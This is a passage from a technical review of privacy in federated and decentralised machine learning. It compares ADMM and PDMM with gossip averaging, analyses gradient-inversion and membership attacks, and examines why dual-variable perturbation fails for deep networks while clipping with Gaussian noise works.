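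Yu and colleagues also report that very little randomness was enough. With starting values of variance 10⁻⁵, a standard deviation of about 0.003, inverting the masked gradient worked worse than inverting gradient changes or group sums. This result covers one attack on one small network, and a later attack may succeed despite the same noise, as TIGER did where DAGER failed. Hospitals have no reason to keep the starting values this small, since larger ones don't change the final answer.

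The tests may also understate how much observers can learn from gradient changes. Yu and colleagues inverted changes between successive rounds, which shrink towards zero as training settles, and the attack worked less well in later rounds. But their proof shows that observers can calculate the change between any two rounds. A large network often fits its training records almost perfectly by the end, so a hospital's own gradient is then close to zero. The last masked reading is then almost equal to the mask, and subtracting it from an early reading gives almost the exact early gradient. For a hospital that uses all its records in every round, the protection in deep networks could therefore be much smaller than the experiments suggest.

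### Whether decentralised training is more private

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, concluded, contrary to Yu and colleagues, that decentralised training offers no privacy advantage and often reduces privacy. They tested gradient descent with gossip averaging against federated averaging through a server. The users trained ResNet20, an image classifier, on three sets of photographs. Their communication networks included grids with four neighbours per user, random networks of 36 users, and a social network of 32.

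The first problem they found is that a local model fits its owner's data better than other users' data. On a chain of five users, an update from the far end arrives with a weight of only 1/54. A curious neighbour who receives such a model can infer membership more accurately than a federated user, who sees only the global average. The difference lasts until the local models are the same. In random networks, increasing each user's neighbours from 3 to 24 reduced the leak.

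More neighbours create another problem, though. A user who is linked to all of a victim's neighbours can compute the averaged model from which the victim took its last step. Subtracting that model from the victim's next message leaves the gradient. From this gradient, Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed photographs in batches of 16, as well as a server could have. (They also describe active attacks by users who send false models.)

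Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, tried to resolve the disagreement by calculating the mutual information in four arrangements. Assuming independent Gaussian gradients, they ranked the arrangements from most to least revealing: a server without secure aggregation, neighbours without it, neighbours with it, and a server with it. Gradient inversion on ResNet18 with ten clients gave the same order. They argue that Pasquini and colleagues assume an uncompromised server and rely on a single type of membership attack. When Ji and colleagues ran two membership attacks, the results contradicted each other.

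Their ranking depends on averaging over observers. In a ring of five hospitals, the formula puts the leak to neighbours without secure aggregation at half the leak to a server, because half of the other hospitals are neighbours, yet both neighbours see the whole gradient. The formula counts no leak to the other two hospitals, although El Mrini and colleagues showed that curious participants can reconstruct data from far beyond their neighbours.

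| Study | Decentralised protocol | Compared with | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | gossip averaging of models | federated averaging, with a user or the server as attacker | neighbours learn more than federated users, and sometimes as much as the server |
| Yu and colleagues | PDMM with random starting values | gradients sent openly to a server | no gain for logistic regression, less leakage in deep networks |
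| Ji and colleagues | averaging of gradients among neighbours | the same, with and without secure aggregation | less leakage than a plain server, more than one with secure aggregation |

So the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The central arrangement reveals less if the hospitals trust a server or use secure aggregation. If they have neither, plain gossip gives each hospital's unmasked update to all its neighbours, while random starting values hide part of it. Yu and colleagues also think the conflict is likely due to different protocols and threat models, and consider a direct comparison difficult.

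One finding of Pasquini and colleagues probably carries over to ADMM and PDMM, because their membership attack needs only the local models, which random starting values don't hide. The membership test by Yu and colleagues used group sums of gradients, so it doesn't show whether the finding carries over. Independent evidence is also scarce. In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues list only two works that use ADMM or PDMM for decentralised federated learning, one of them by Yu and colleagues. Qiongxiu Li, who co-developed the original method, co-wrote the paper by Yu and colleagues, the survey, and the comparison by Ji and colleagues.

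### Why an exact result is not differentially private

Random starting values protect the messages during training, but the finished model reveals as much as it would without them. Someone who knows every patient's stay except one can calculate the missing stay from the exact joint average, whatever starting values the hospitals chose for their auxiliary variables. As with any method that converges to the exact answer, the full run does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

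Li, Heusdens and Christensen show this in a simulation of averaging with PDMM. The first message fully revealed a participant's value when the starting values were zero. With random starting values, no round leaked more than the final average revealed, and at the end the leak was the same for both versions. To protect patients from a company that holds the finished model, the hospitals still need noise that changes the model.

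Low mutual information does not replace a differential privacy guarantee, because mutual information is an average over the data and the randomness. An algorithm that publishes twenty yes-or-no attributes of a patient in one run out of a thousand, and nothing in the others, leaks at most 0.02 bits per run on average. Differential privacy would count the probability of such a run in δ.

Other methods that aim for exact convergence must shrink their noise over time. In *Robust Distributed Nonconvex Optimization Enabling Communication Acceleration and Privacy Protection* (2026), participants perturb two exchanged variables in every round, and the proof requires the noise to diminish. The paper acknowledges that diminishing noise may compromise privacy and recommends stopping once the model is accurate enough. With random starting values, the mask on the gradient does not shrink, but an observer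 can subtract it.

Recent work extends random starts from averages to other calculations. *Optimal Privacy-Preserving Distributed Median Consensus* (2025) covers the median, and Yu, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?*, add the maximum and the trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme values. They prove that computing an exact result always leaks some minimum amount of information to observers who control at least one participant and monitor all traffic. Suppose hospitals 1, 2 and 3 have average stays of 2, 6 and 4 days. If they compute the maximum, these observers learn that it belongs to hospital 2. If they compute the median, the observers learn that it belongs to hospital 3, that hospital 1's average is lower and that hospital 2's is higher.

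When computing the maximum, their algorithm can reach this minimum without encrypting even the starting values. In each round, a participant sends the larger of its own value and a number computed from the auxiliary variables. With suitable starting values, that number stays above the private value of everyone except the participant with the maximum, so the others never send their private values. Observers learn only that those values are smaller than the maximum.

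## Participants who break the protocol

The defences so far assume that everyone follows the protocol. A malicious participant could send a false model, leave out its noise or pass the model to an accomplice. A hospital that adds enough noise to its own dual variable keeps its privacy guarantee whatever the others do, but defences that rely on other participants' noise, limited views or secret starting values can fail.

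### What a false message can change

In the peer-to-peer form, the neighbours' messages enter hospital i's local problem through its dual variable and through the midpoints in the penalty term. Expanding the penalty term gives

η Σⱼ ‖w − ½(wᵢ(t) + wⱼ(t))‖² = ηdᵢ‖w‖² − η Σⱼ (wᵢ(t) + wⱼ(t))·w + a constant

Neighbours' messages, like the dual variable, affect only the part of the hospital's objective that is linear in w. A neighbour that sends false messages can therefore add a linear term to the objective, but can't change its curvature or the loss on the hospital's records.

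Suppose the two hospitals would first broadcast 1 and 3 under the protocol, but hospital 2 sends 103 instead. The midpoint rises from 2 to 52, and hospital 1's dual falls from −0.5 to −25.5. Hospital 1's next model is ½ × (2 + 51 + 52) = 52.5 instead of 2.5. Replacing one of hospital 1's 100 patients still moves that model by at most 0.05, so hospital 1 needs no more noise than before.

Zhang and Zhu consider only adversaries who observe, but their one-round proof also covers adversaries who send false messages. The proof holds earlier messages fixed, so even if they are false, they cancel when the two datasets are compared, and they don't appear in the determinant.

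A malicious neighbour can also choose each message after studying the hospital's earlier broadcasts. This doesn't change the total privacy loss under basic composition. The neighbour learns about the records only through the broadcasts, so given everything sent before, its messages have the same probabilities under both datasets.

### Conditions that must hold for every message

The proof is valid only if its bounds hold at every model a neighbour could force on the hospital. Logistic regression meets this condition, since one record's gradient is never longer than 1, but squared loss does not. Suppose a hospital predicts y from a single feature x, both between −1 and 1, with loss ½(wx − y)². While w stays between −1 and 1, no gradient is longer than 2. If a neighbour pushes w to 100, a record with x = 1 and y = 0 has a gradient of 100, and noise based on a bound of 2 is far too weak.

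Clipping removes this problem because it caps a participant's contribution for any global model g they receive. Cyffers and colleagues used it in their Lasso experiment. For losses with slope at most 1, their privacy guarantee against the server also holds when participants receive false global models, because their sensitivity bound applies to every g.

The server could still ask for too many contributions. In the example with 1,000 participants, 50 contributions gave ε = 7.8 against the server, and 200 would give ε = 17.6. Participants therefore need to count their own contributions and stop at their limit.

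A neighbour can also weaken the privacy guarantee by staying silent. For the hospital with 100 records, one neighbour and ρ = 0.01, the penalty term kept the deduction for the determinant at 0.005. If the neighbour drops out and the hospital removes the penalty term, the deduction should rise to 0.45. If the hospital doesn't recalculate it, it can only claim ε = 0.74 for that round instead of the intended 0.3. The hospital can avoid this by reusing the neighbour's last message. The solver must also reach the minimum for extreme inputs, unless the hospital has a proof that allows for inexact solutions.

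A malicious neighbour can bring the actual leak closer to the limit even when the guarantee holds. For example, two candidate records with label +1 and features (0.995, −0.1) and (−0.995, −0.1) have logistic gradients about 1 apart when all weights are zero. If the neighbour can hold the weights near (0, 40), the model is badly wrong about both records and the distance rises to 1.95, so the averaging attack needs only about a quarter as many rounds. Leakage estimates based on honest runs are therefore unreliable here, but the ε from the proof remains valid.

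### When others leave out their noise

When participants add less noise because they rely on secure aggregation, each one's protection depends on the others' noise. In the example with 1,000 participants and 50 contributions each, noise of σ = 4.4γ gave ε = 1 against the server. If half of the participants add no noise, the variance of the total noise halves and the Rényi total doubles. The table shows how ε changes with the share of participants who omit their noise, and how much noise each participant would have to add to keep ε at 1 if that share might omit it.

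| Participants omitting noise | ε with σ = 4.4γ | σ needed for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.4γ |
| 10% | 1.1 | 4.6γ |
| 50% | 1.4 | 6.2γ |
| 90% | 3.3 | 13.9γ |
| All but one | 52 | 139γ |

These are estimates, like the earlier figures for an observer who sees only averages. They suggest that a few cheating participants do little harm, but that a faulty software update that disables the noise for nearly everyone would be serious. Secure aggregation would also hide the fault, because nobody would see the individual messages.

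In *SoK*, a review of systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) give the general rule for tolerating t participants who omit or subtract their noise. If n participants together need noise of variance σ², each should add noise of variance σ²/(n − t) instead of σ²/n. The extra noise reduces accuracy when everyone is honest. In their federated tests on small images, with 100 clients per round, preparing for 99 dishonest clients lowered accuracy by up to 70 percentage points. In a simulation with handwritten characters and a larger network, accuracy hardly changed until t reached about 90 of 100, and preparing for 99 lowered it by only about 10%. Both tests used gradient methods rather than ADMM.

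Participants could instead prove cryptographically that they drew their noise correctly, but Capano and colleagues report that proving a single Gaussian sample can take hours. Several servers can also generate the noise jointly, so that no server knows it or can leave it out. In Capano and colleagues' tests, generating noise this way made federated training take almost ten times as long.

Dual variable perturbation with local noise doesn't need these checks. A hospital that adds the full amount of noise itself keeps its ε even if every other participant adds none. The protection from randomising labels before training also doesn't depend on what others do.

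### False routes and exposed starting values

The random walk of Cyffers and colleagues relies on others in more ways, because later participants must add noise, take the prescribed step and choose the next recipient at random. A malicious participant could multiply the model by 100 before passing it on. That would also multiply the trace of earlier participants' data by 100, so later noise would hide very little of it. The malicious participant could also keep sending the model back to the same target to collect more contributions. The target still has the local guarantee from its own noise, as long as it limits how often it takes part.

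Random starting values give no such protection to a hospital without an honest neighbour. If participants can choose their neighbours freely, an attacker could create several false identities and make them the hospital's only neighbours.

A malicious neighbour can also learn more from the gradient changes that this method reveals. By sending false auxiliary variables, the neighbour can keep the hospital's model moving in new directions instead of letting it settle. For least squares, this can speed up recovery of the sums of products between features. For logistic regression, the labels still cancel out of the gradient changes, so false messages don't directly expose them.

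Neural networks with ReLU may be more exposed. If a neighbour can push the model to weights at which every first-layer neuron outputs zero for every record, the gradient of that layer is zero. The masked reading then equals the mask, which the neighbour can subtract from readings in other rounds. This follows from the equations, but Yu and colleagues didn't test it.

### Active attacks in practice

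Pasquini and colleagues tested active attacks on gradient descent with gossip averaging. In their echo attack, a malicious neighbour estimates the part of a victim's update that comes from the victim's own data, then sends it back in place of a real model. The victim averages it in and fits its own data increasingly closely, which makes membership inference easier. On a grid of 36 users, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data was, on average, about ten times as large for the victim as for other users. Victims with few neighbours were easier to influence.

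Pasquini and colleagues' state-override attack requires the attacker to be connected to all of the victim's neighbours. The attacker sends a message that cancels the neighbours' models in the average and leaves the victim with weights the attacker has designed to make individual records stand out in the gradient. The victim's next update reveals that gradient. The researchers used this two-round attack to reconstruct photographs from a batch of 64. It works best if the attacker sends its message last, but they achieved comparable results using the neighbours' models from the previous round.

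A malicious server in ordinary federated learning can set the weights directly. *ARES* (2026) lists several attacks since 2022 that do this and adds one that handles large batches without changing the network's architecture. Capano and colleagues also cite attacks that poison the training data. In one, eight mislabelled samples raised by 52 percentage points the share of members that a membership attack correctly identified.

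They also cite evidence that noise stops such attacks only when ε is small. When a malicious server altered the network to separate clients' gradients, noise at ε of about 1,000 was ineffective, but noise at ε of about 0.1 made reconstruction little better than random guessing.

None of these attacks was run against ADMM or PDMM. The update rule suggests that ADMM is open to something similar. Substituting the latest dual update into the local problem gives, without noise,

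wᵢ(t+1) = the average of the wⱼ(t) − (∇Lᵢ(wᵢ(t+1)) + 2λᵢ(t−1)) / (2ηdᵢ)

An attacker who receives the other neighbours' models can cancel them in the average, as in state override. The hospital's own loss still pulls the result away from the attacker's target, so the attacker controls the result less precisely than it would control a plain average.

### Hiding updates while looking for poison

To reject poisoned messages, a hospital or server has to compare individual messages, but secure aggregation hides them. Noise makes the comparison harder even where the messages are visible. Suppose 1,000 participants each add a noise vector of length N. Averaging shrinks the noise to about N/32. If 100 of the participants instead add false vectors of length N that all point the same way, they shift the average by N/10, about three times as far as the noise does, and checking the vectors' lengths wouldn't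 catch them.

Robust aggregation rules, which limit the influence of unusual messages, can increase leakage. Pasquini and colleagues tested a rule under which each user pulls received models to within a fixed distance of its own model before averaging. This limits what an attacker can inject, but gives the user's own data more weight in the models the user sends. The rule strengthened their echo attack. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) adds that attackers can tune their messages to stay within the tolerances of robust aggregation.

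Secure aggregation does not reliably hide messages from active attackers either. Two colluding participants can arrange for their sums to differ only by the victim's update, then subtract one sum from the other to recover it. According to Pasquini and colleagues, this works even if everyone can verify that the sums are correct.

Cryptography can reconcile some of these aims. Zero-knowledge proofs let a participant show that its update lies within an allowed range without revealing the update, but the false vectors of length N would pass that test. CafCor, one of the systems reviewed by Capano and colleagues, gives less weight to updates that disproportionately increase the group's variance, so it could detect many false vectors pointing the same way. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) describes a peer-to-peer framework that runs existing robust rules inside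 a cryptographic protocol. The protocol keeps updates confidential and enforces correct execution even if some peers behave arbitrarily, but it resists poisoning only as well as the chosen rule does.

These systems don't use ADMM, but a hospital that adds its own noise to the dual can simply limit how far each received model may lie from the hospital's own last broadcast. An observer already knows both, so this step uses no private data and leaves ε unchanged. With a limit of 5 days, hospital 1 would treat the false message of 103 as 6, and its next model would be 4 instead of 52.5. The limit may make the hospital's models depend more on its own patients, but the guarantee already allows for that. The privacy proof doesn't establish whether ADMM would still converge to a useful model under sustained attack.

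## Where the argument fails for deep networks

The one-round privacy proof for noise in the dual variable holds even if neighbours send false messages, but it covers only convex models such as logistic regression. Neural networks violate almost all of its assumptions about the local problem, including the assumption that there is a single best model.

### A loss with two lowest points

Zhang and Zhu match every broadcast model with exactly one noise vector, which requires a local problem with a single minimum. Even a tiny network can violate this. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by the same weight w twice, so that it predicts w²x. If a hospital has 100 records with x = 1 and target values that average 1, its average squared error is, up to a constant,

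(w² − 1)²

This function has two lowest points, w = 1 and w = −1, with a peak between them at w = 0. Adding a noise term rw tilts the function. If r is positive, the lowest point lies to the left of −1, and if r is negative, it lies to the right of 1. No value of r puts it between −1 and 1, so the hospital never broadcasts a model in that range.

The equation in the proof does not account for the gap, because it finds the noise behind a model by setting the slope to zero. For w = 0.9, it gives r = 0.684. But with that noise, the slope is also zero at w = 0.18 and w = −1.08, and the global minimum is at w = −1.08.

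The gap depends on the records. If one patient's target value is 2 instead of 1, the average rises to 1.01 and the gap runs from −1.005 to 1.005. The hospital could broadcast 1.002 with the first dataset but not with the second, so an observer who sees 1.002 can rule out the second dataset with certainty, which no finite ε allows.

Allowing a small δ doesn't help. Near w = 1, the changed record shifts the slope of the loss by about 0.04. In a convex problem, Laplace noise with an average size of 0.04 would hide this shift with ε = 1, not counting the determinant's contribution. Here, 63% of runs on the first dataset lead to a model that the second can't produce, so δ would have to be at least 0.63.

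In practice, a solver moves downhill from a starting point rather than searching for the lowest point overall. Starting at w = 0 gives the same gap. A solver that starts at w = 1 stays in the right-hand valley unless r exceeds 1.54, which almost never happens with noise this small, so the failure becomes negligible. But the hospital has to know that no neighbouring dataset puts a ridge near its starting point. It can check this easily for one weight but has no practical way to do so for millions.

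### Restoring a single minimum

ADMM's penalty term can fix this by adding curvature K = 2ηdᵢ to the local problem. The curvature of (w² − 1)² is 12w² − 4, which is never below −4. If K is above 4, the local problem is therefore convex again, each r has exactly one minimum, and the gap disappears.

K must be well above 4, because the probability density of a broadcast is proportional to the curvature at that model. With K = 4.05, the curvature at w = 0 is 0.05 under the first dataset and 0.01 under the second. The hospital is five times as likely to broadcast a model very close to 0 under the first dataset as under the second, which alone adds 1.6 to ε. With K = 5, the curvatures are 1 and 0.96, and the added amount falls to 0.04.

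A large penalty slows training. Suppose two neighbouring hospitals both hold w = 0.5. Without noise or duals, their next model is 0.76 if K = 5 but only 0.53 if K = 50.

Slightly larger networks can need a far larger K. If the two layers have separate weights u and v, the loss for x = 1 and a target of 1 is (uv − 1)². Its curvature in one direction is −198 at u = v = 10 and −19,998 at u = v = 100, so no fixed K makes the problem convex everywhere. A hospital could confine the weights to a fixed region, but it would need a proven bound on the curvature throughout that region. Such bounds are seldom available for deep networks, and a very loose one would force K so high that the model hardly moves.

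### Curvature and gradients without a bound

The determinant stays under control in logistic regression because each record curves the loss only along its own feature vector. In a network, one record can curve the loss in every direction. If the curvature in each of v directions can change by a relative amount κ, the hospital has to deduct

v ln(1 + κ)

from its privacy budget. For κ = 0.0025, as in the earlier example with 100 records, the deduction is 0.26 for 105 weights and 2.5 million for a billion.

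This is a worst case, because a record may curve the loss strongly in only a few directions. A proof that used this fact would have to bound a record's total curvature over all directions, at every model the hospital might broadcast. Existing theory points to the same difficulty. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) cites earlier work in which the privacy loss can grow with the number of parameters when the model lacks the structure of logistic regression.

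Even for linear models, the largest curvature one record can add, β, must stay below the strength of the regulariser, λ. The bound in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) includes a determinant term of −ln(1 − β/λ), which becomes infinite when β reaches λ.

A further problem with ReLU networks is that the loss can have a kink where a neuron's weighted input, w·x + b, is zero and the neuron switches off. Minima often lie exactly on kinks, because a whole range of tilts leads to the same point. The kink's position depends on the record x, so a hospital that holds x may have a real chance of broadcasting weights that satisfy w·x + b = 0 exactly, while without x the chance would be zero. Smooth activation functions avoid this particular problem.

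The size of the noise also depends on an upper limit on the length of one record's gradient, which is 1 in logistic regression. For the loss (uv − 1)², the gradient has length 2,800 at u = v = 10 and keeps growing with the weights, so noise chosen for a limit of 1 is far too small to hide it.

### Solvers that stop early

The proof also assumes that the hospital finds the exact minimum. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) calls this impractical for large-scale optimisation. The usual fix is to add noise a second time. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (2019) does this, and Ding and colleagues brought the method to ADMM.

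Watkins and Arora show that convex problems don't need the second noise. They draw Gaussian noise once, run ordinary gradient descent on the tilted loss from a public starting point, and release the last model. After enough steps, each noise vector leads to a different model, so the density argument works without reaching the exact minimum. For logistic regression with a million records, 10,000 features and a regulariser of strength 0.01, their main theorem gives ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷ after 1,319 steps. A more precise calculation lowers this to 519 steps. As the number of steps grows, their determinant term approaches half that of the classical proof, consistent with the tighter bound of 1 + κ.

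They also show that the starting point must not depend on the noise. Suppose the loss is ½w² + bw, where b is private, and the noise adds zw. The minimum is −(b + z). If the solver starts at z and stops halfway to the minimum, it returns

½z − ½(b + z) = −½b

The noise cancels, so the output reveals b exactly. An ADMM participant can avoid this by drawing fresh noise each round and starting each local solve from its last broadcast.

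Watkins and Arora's result requires strong convexity, a limit on the curvature, and a limit on how quickly the curvature changes. They also use the structure of models like logistic regression to obtain a privacy bound that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Their result therefore makes dual variable perturbation more practical for convex models but doesn't extend it to deep networks.

### Objective perturbation without convexity

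The noise can stay in the objective without assuming convexity. In *Oracle Efficient Private Non-Convex Optimization*, Neel, Roth and colleagues (2019) restrict the weights to a finite set of points, such as a grid, with a minimum distance between any two. Suppose a noise vector makes model w optimal on one dataset. They show that a fixed shift of the noise in favour of w makes it optimal on any neighbouring dataset too. Every other model is at least the minimum distance away, so the shift gives w an advantage over it that is larger than changing one record can remove. This requires all weight vectors to have the same length, so Neel and colleagues map them onto a sphere in a space with one extra dimension.

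The noise has to be large enough to hide the shift, and a finer grid needs more noise. Suppose the weight vector has length at most 10, the grid step is 0.01, and one record's loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula for the noise gives a standard deviation of about 240,000 per coordinate when the loss is summed over the records.

Neel and colleagues' second algorithm allows continuous weights and needs only a bounded loss that doesn't change too steeply, but both of their algorithms rely on a solver that can find the best model overall. They tested the first on the Adult income data with an integer-programming solver, which can certify that it has found the best model. Directly minimising the number of wrong predictions gave better results than private logistic regression. But this was a linear classifier, and no comparable solver exists for a deep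 network.

*Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (2026) adds a random quadratic term to the objective as well as a linear one, so the sensitivity depends on the quadratic term rather than on a bound on the gradients. According to Watkins and Arora, the method still assumes smoothness and restricts the rank of the curvature, so it doesn't remove the difficulty for networks either.

### Noise in a billion dimensions

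Even if every other assumption held, Zhang and Zhu's noise would be far too large for a big network. At ε = 0.3 per round, its average length is 700 for 105 weights and 6.7 billion for a billion weights. In their setting, the summed gradients of n records have length at most n, so a participant would need billions of records before the sum could exceed the noise. Their theorem on accuracy also requires a number of records proportional to v ln(v/q). For q = 0.05, that number is about 30 million times larger at a billion weights than at 105.

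The length of Gaussian noise grows more slowly. At the standard deviation of 98 per entry that gave a total ε of 1 over 100 rounds, it rises from 1,000 to only 3.1 million.

The noise does less damage than its total length suggests, because most of it points in directions unrelated to the gradient. Along the gradient, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 98 regardless of the number of weights, while the standard deviation of Zhang and Zhu's noise rises from 69 to about 210,000 as the number of weights grows. Gaussian noise is therefore usable in a large model if enough records contribute, but Zhang and Zhu's noise is not.

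### Clipping and Gaussian noise

For networks, the standard method gives up exact minimisation. A participant takes a model that the observers already know, computes the gradient g of each record at that model, and shortens any gradient longer than a threshold C:

clipped g = g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

It then sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise. Replacing one record changes the sum by at most 2C. *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (2023) gives the same reasoning: clipping limits the sensitivity, so Gaussian noise is enough for differential privacy.

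This argument doesn't require convexity, because it doesn't involve a minimum, a determinant or a second derivative. It also holds at kinks, where the participant can use any vector in place of the gradient as long as it clips that vector. However, each record's gradient must not depend on other records. Batch normalisation violates this condition because it rescales each record using the averages of its batch.

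Clipping protects privacy but can send training in the wrong direction. Suppose a model has one weight, one record has a gradient of 10, and three others have gradients of −1. The true sum is 7, but with a clipping threshold of C = 1, the clipped sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the weight moves in the opposite direction. A larger C reduces this distortion but requires proportionally more noise.

Clipping can't simply be added to dual variable perturbation with exact minimisation. In logistic regression, the clipped gradients are still the gradients of a convex loss, which rises more gently for badly predicted records. But in a deep network they generally aren't the gradients of any function, so the hospital has no objective to minimise and has to take explicit gradient steps instead.

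### What is left for the dual variable

ADMM can take such steps with the formula that recycled ADMM uses for the model in even rounds, if each round uses a fresh noisy average of the clipped gradients in place of the reused gradient. This average is the only part of the formula that depends on the records. As with DP-ADMM, the participant could add the noise to the dual variable instead and get the same broadcast. In that sense, dual variable perturbation does extend to deep networks, but it amounts to private gradient descent. The privacy loss depends on the clipping, the noise and the number of gradient evaluations, and would be the same if the participants removed the dual variable from the algorithm.

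The dual variable still corrects for differences between the participants' data. But it now adds up differences between noisy broadcasts, so it also carries noise from earlier rounds into later ones. Whether the correction is worth this extra noise depends on how different the datasets are and how small ε is.

The server form allows more local work between messages. A participant can train its network for hundreds of steps with any solver, clip its whole contribution, add Gaussian noise and send the result. Replacing the participant's entire dataset then changes the clipped contribution by at most twice the clipping threshold, so the noise gives participant-level protection even if the loss isn't convex. Secure aggregation still helps because its benefit comes from summing the participants' noise, which doesn't depend on the shape of the loss.

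The extra protection in the random walk of Cyffers and colleagues doesn't carry over to deep networks. It relies on maps that never move two starting points further apart, but near the ridge of the double-well loss, a gradient descent step of size 0.1 from w = 0.01 and w = −0.01 increases the distance between them by about 40%. Even an exact fix for the gap in the original proof would therefore leave networks with only the local guarantee.

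### ADMM and PDMM on deep networks

Researchers have trained deep networks with ADMM, although the convex theory no longer guarantees the result. *DP-FedSOFIM* (Nair, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. FedADMM uses duals to cope with clients whose data and computing resources differ, and it needs about as much communication as federated averaging. The 2025 Bayesian version of federated ADMM leads to variants that resemble Newton's method and the optimiser Adam. Nair and colleagues also cite a 2021 study that found favourable convergence properties for ADMM in non-convex network training.

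Pulling the participants' networks towards agreement can make their predictions worse. Suppose one hospital has reached w = 1 in the double-well example and another has reached w = −1. Both networks make perfect predictions, because the predictions depend only on w². But the penalty term pulls the two models towards their midpoint, w = 0, where the network always predicts 0. Larger networks have many such equivalent solutions, since swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the predictions. Starting all participants from the same model reduces this risk.

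Random starting values for the auxiliary variables can also change the trained network. The component that cancels at every participant still has no effect, but a random draw contains other components that tilt the first local problems. Their influence fades in a convex problem with one solution, but in the double-well problem they can determine whether training ends near 1 or near −1. Yu and colleagues found that networks trained with PDMM were about as accurate as those trained through a server, so the change need not be harmful. But the trained model is no longer guaranteed to match the one trained without noise, and they give no ε for their protection of deep networks.

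Most work combining ADMM with differential privacy has addressed convex problems. *Differentially Private ADMM Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2020) adds Gaussian noise to the gradient and analyses smooth convex losses. It also proposes a version with momentum, which was more accurate than the basic version only when ε was above a threshold.

*Differentially Private Federated Learning via Inexact ADMM with Multiple Local Updates* (Ryu and Kim, 2022) comes closer to ordinary federated training. Each participant solves a sequence of convex subproblems with Laplace noise in the objective. On MNIST and FEMNIST, two sets of handwritten characters, the test error was up to 31% lower than that of an existing private algorithm at the same ε. However, the privacy guarantee applies to each iteration, so the privacy loss of the full run is larger than the stated ε.

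Some recent peer-to-peer methods add noise directly to the gradient. *Enhancing Privacy in Decentralized Min-Max Optimization* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this without ADMM, for non-convex problems that minimise the loss over some variables and maximise it over others. The agents exchange model variables computed from noisy gradients, so they don't need to add noise to the variables.

### Private training of large models

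In 2025 and 2026, private federated training typically uses clipping and Gaussian noise without duals. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes the standard algorithm, DP-FedAvg. Each selected client runs several local steps on random subsets of its data, clips every record's gradient, adds noise to the average, and sends the total change in its model to a server. Clients may choose different values of ε. Xu and colleagues had the server consider these values when selecting clients, which improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 10%.

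*DP-FedAdamW* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to larger networks. Its clients use AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Privacy noise makes AdamW overestimate the size of the gradients, so the method subtracts the noise's known contribution. It also steers each client towards the average direction of all clients. The privacy guarantee covers single training examples.

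The table gives test accuracy for Swin-Base, an image transformer, when clients have very different mixtures of classes. DP-SCAFFOLD adds control variates to DP-FedAvg. These are stored vectors that correct for the difference between a client's gradient and the average. δ is 10⁻⁵ for the two CIFAR datasets and 10⁻⁶ for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dataset | ε | DP-FedAvg | DP-SCAFFOLD | DP-FedAdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
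| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 66.5% | 66.4% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 88.0% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 19.7% | 22.4% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 57.7% | 59.9% | 65.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 20.7% | 20.9% | 34.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3 | 45.3% | 47.1% | 52.5% |

Stronger privacy reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. Even with the best method, lowering ε from 3 to 1 reduces accuracy by 35 percentage points on CIFAR-100, compared with 12 on CIFAR-10. The total loss from privacy is larger, because training at ε = 3 already includes noise.

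Liu, Miao and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-Base with a fixed amount of noise. DP-FedAdamW reached 91.2% accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews and 78.7% in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. DP-FedAvg reached 49.1% and 35.5%, about what guessing would achieve with two and three possible answers. The choice of optimiser therefore mattered far more in this test than any of the accounting refinements for small models.

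These ε values need care when the server is not trusted. In the privacy theorem of Liu, Miao and colleagues, ε bounds what a third party can learn from the final model. The corresponding ε for the server is larger by a factor of √(N/l), where N is the number of clients and l is the fraction selected per round. With 100 clients and a tenth of them selected, an ε of 1 would become about 32.

Private fine-tuning also leaves the data from the original training unprotected. *VaultGemma* (2025) instead trains a one-billion-parameter language model with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of data as Google's Gemma 2 models. Its developers argue that private fine-tuning alone can create a false sense of security, because a model may already have memorised personal information. VaultGemma shows that clipping and noise can work at a billion parameters, where Zhang and Zhu's noise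 would be unworkable. But a single developer held the training data, so the project didn't have to bring separate participants into agreement.

Training only a small part of a deep network can also avoid the difficulties of deep networks. Nair and colleagues train on features from a frozen ResNet-20 with 20 clients, at ε values from 0.5 to 10 per record. At ε = 10, their method gained up to 4.6 percentage points over private gradient descent on CIFAR-10 and up to 5.2 on medical images. The method uses noisy gradients and an estimate of curvature rather than dual variables, but if hospitals train only a linear last layer on frozen features, the problem is convex again. For example, five hospitals could use a public network to turn each scan into 512 features and train a two-class logistic regression with 513 weights. Dual variable perturbation would then be valid, provided that the hospitals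 limit the norm of the feature vectors and that the public network was built without their patients' data.

None of the private optimisers that Liu, Miao and colleagues compare uses ADMM's dual variables, and neither does DP-FedAvg or the method of Nair and colleagues. This evidence covers federated fine-tuning and fairly small networks, so it doesn't establish what organisations do when they pretrain a large model together.

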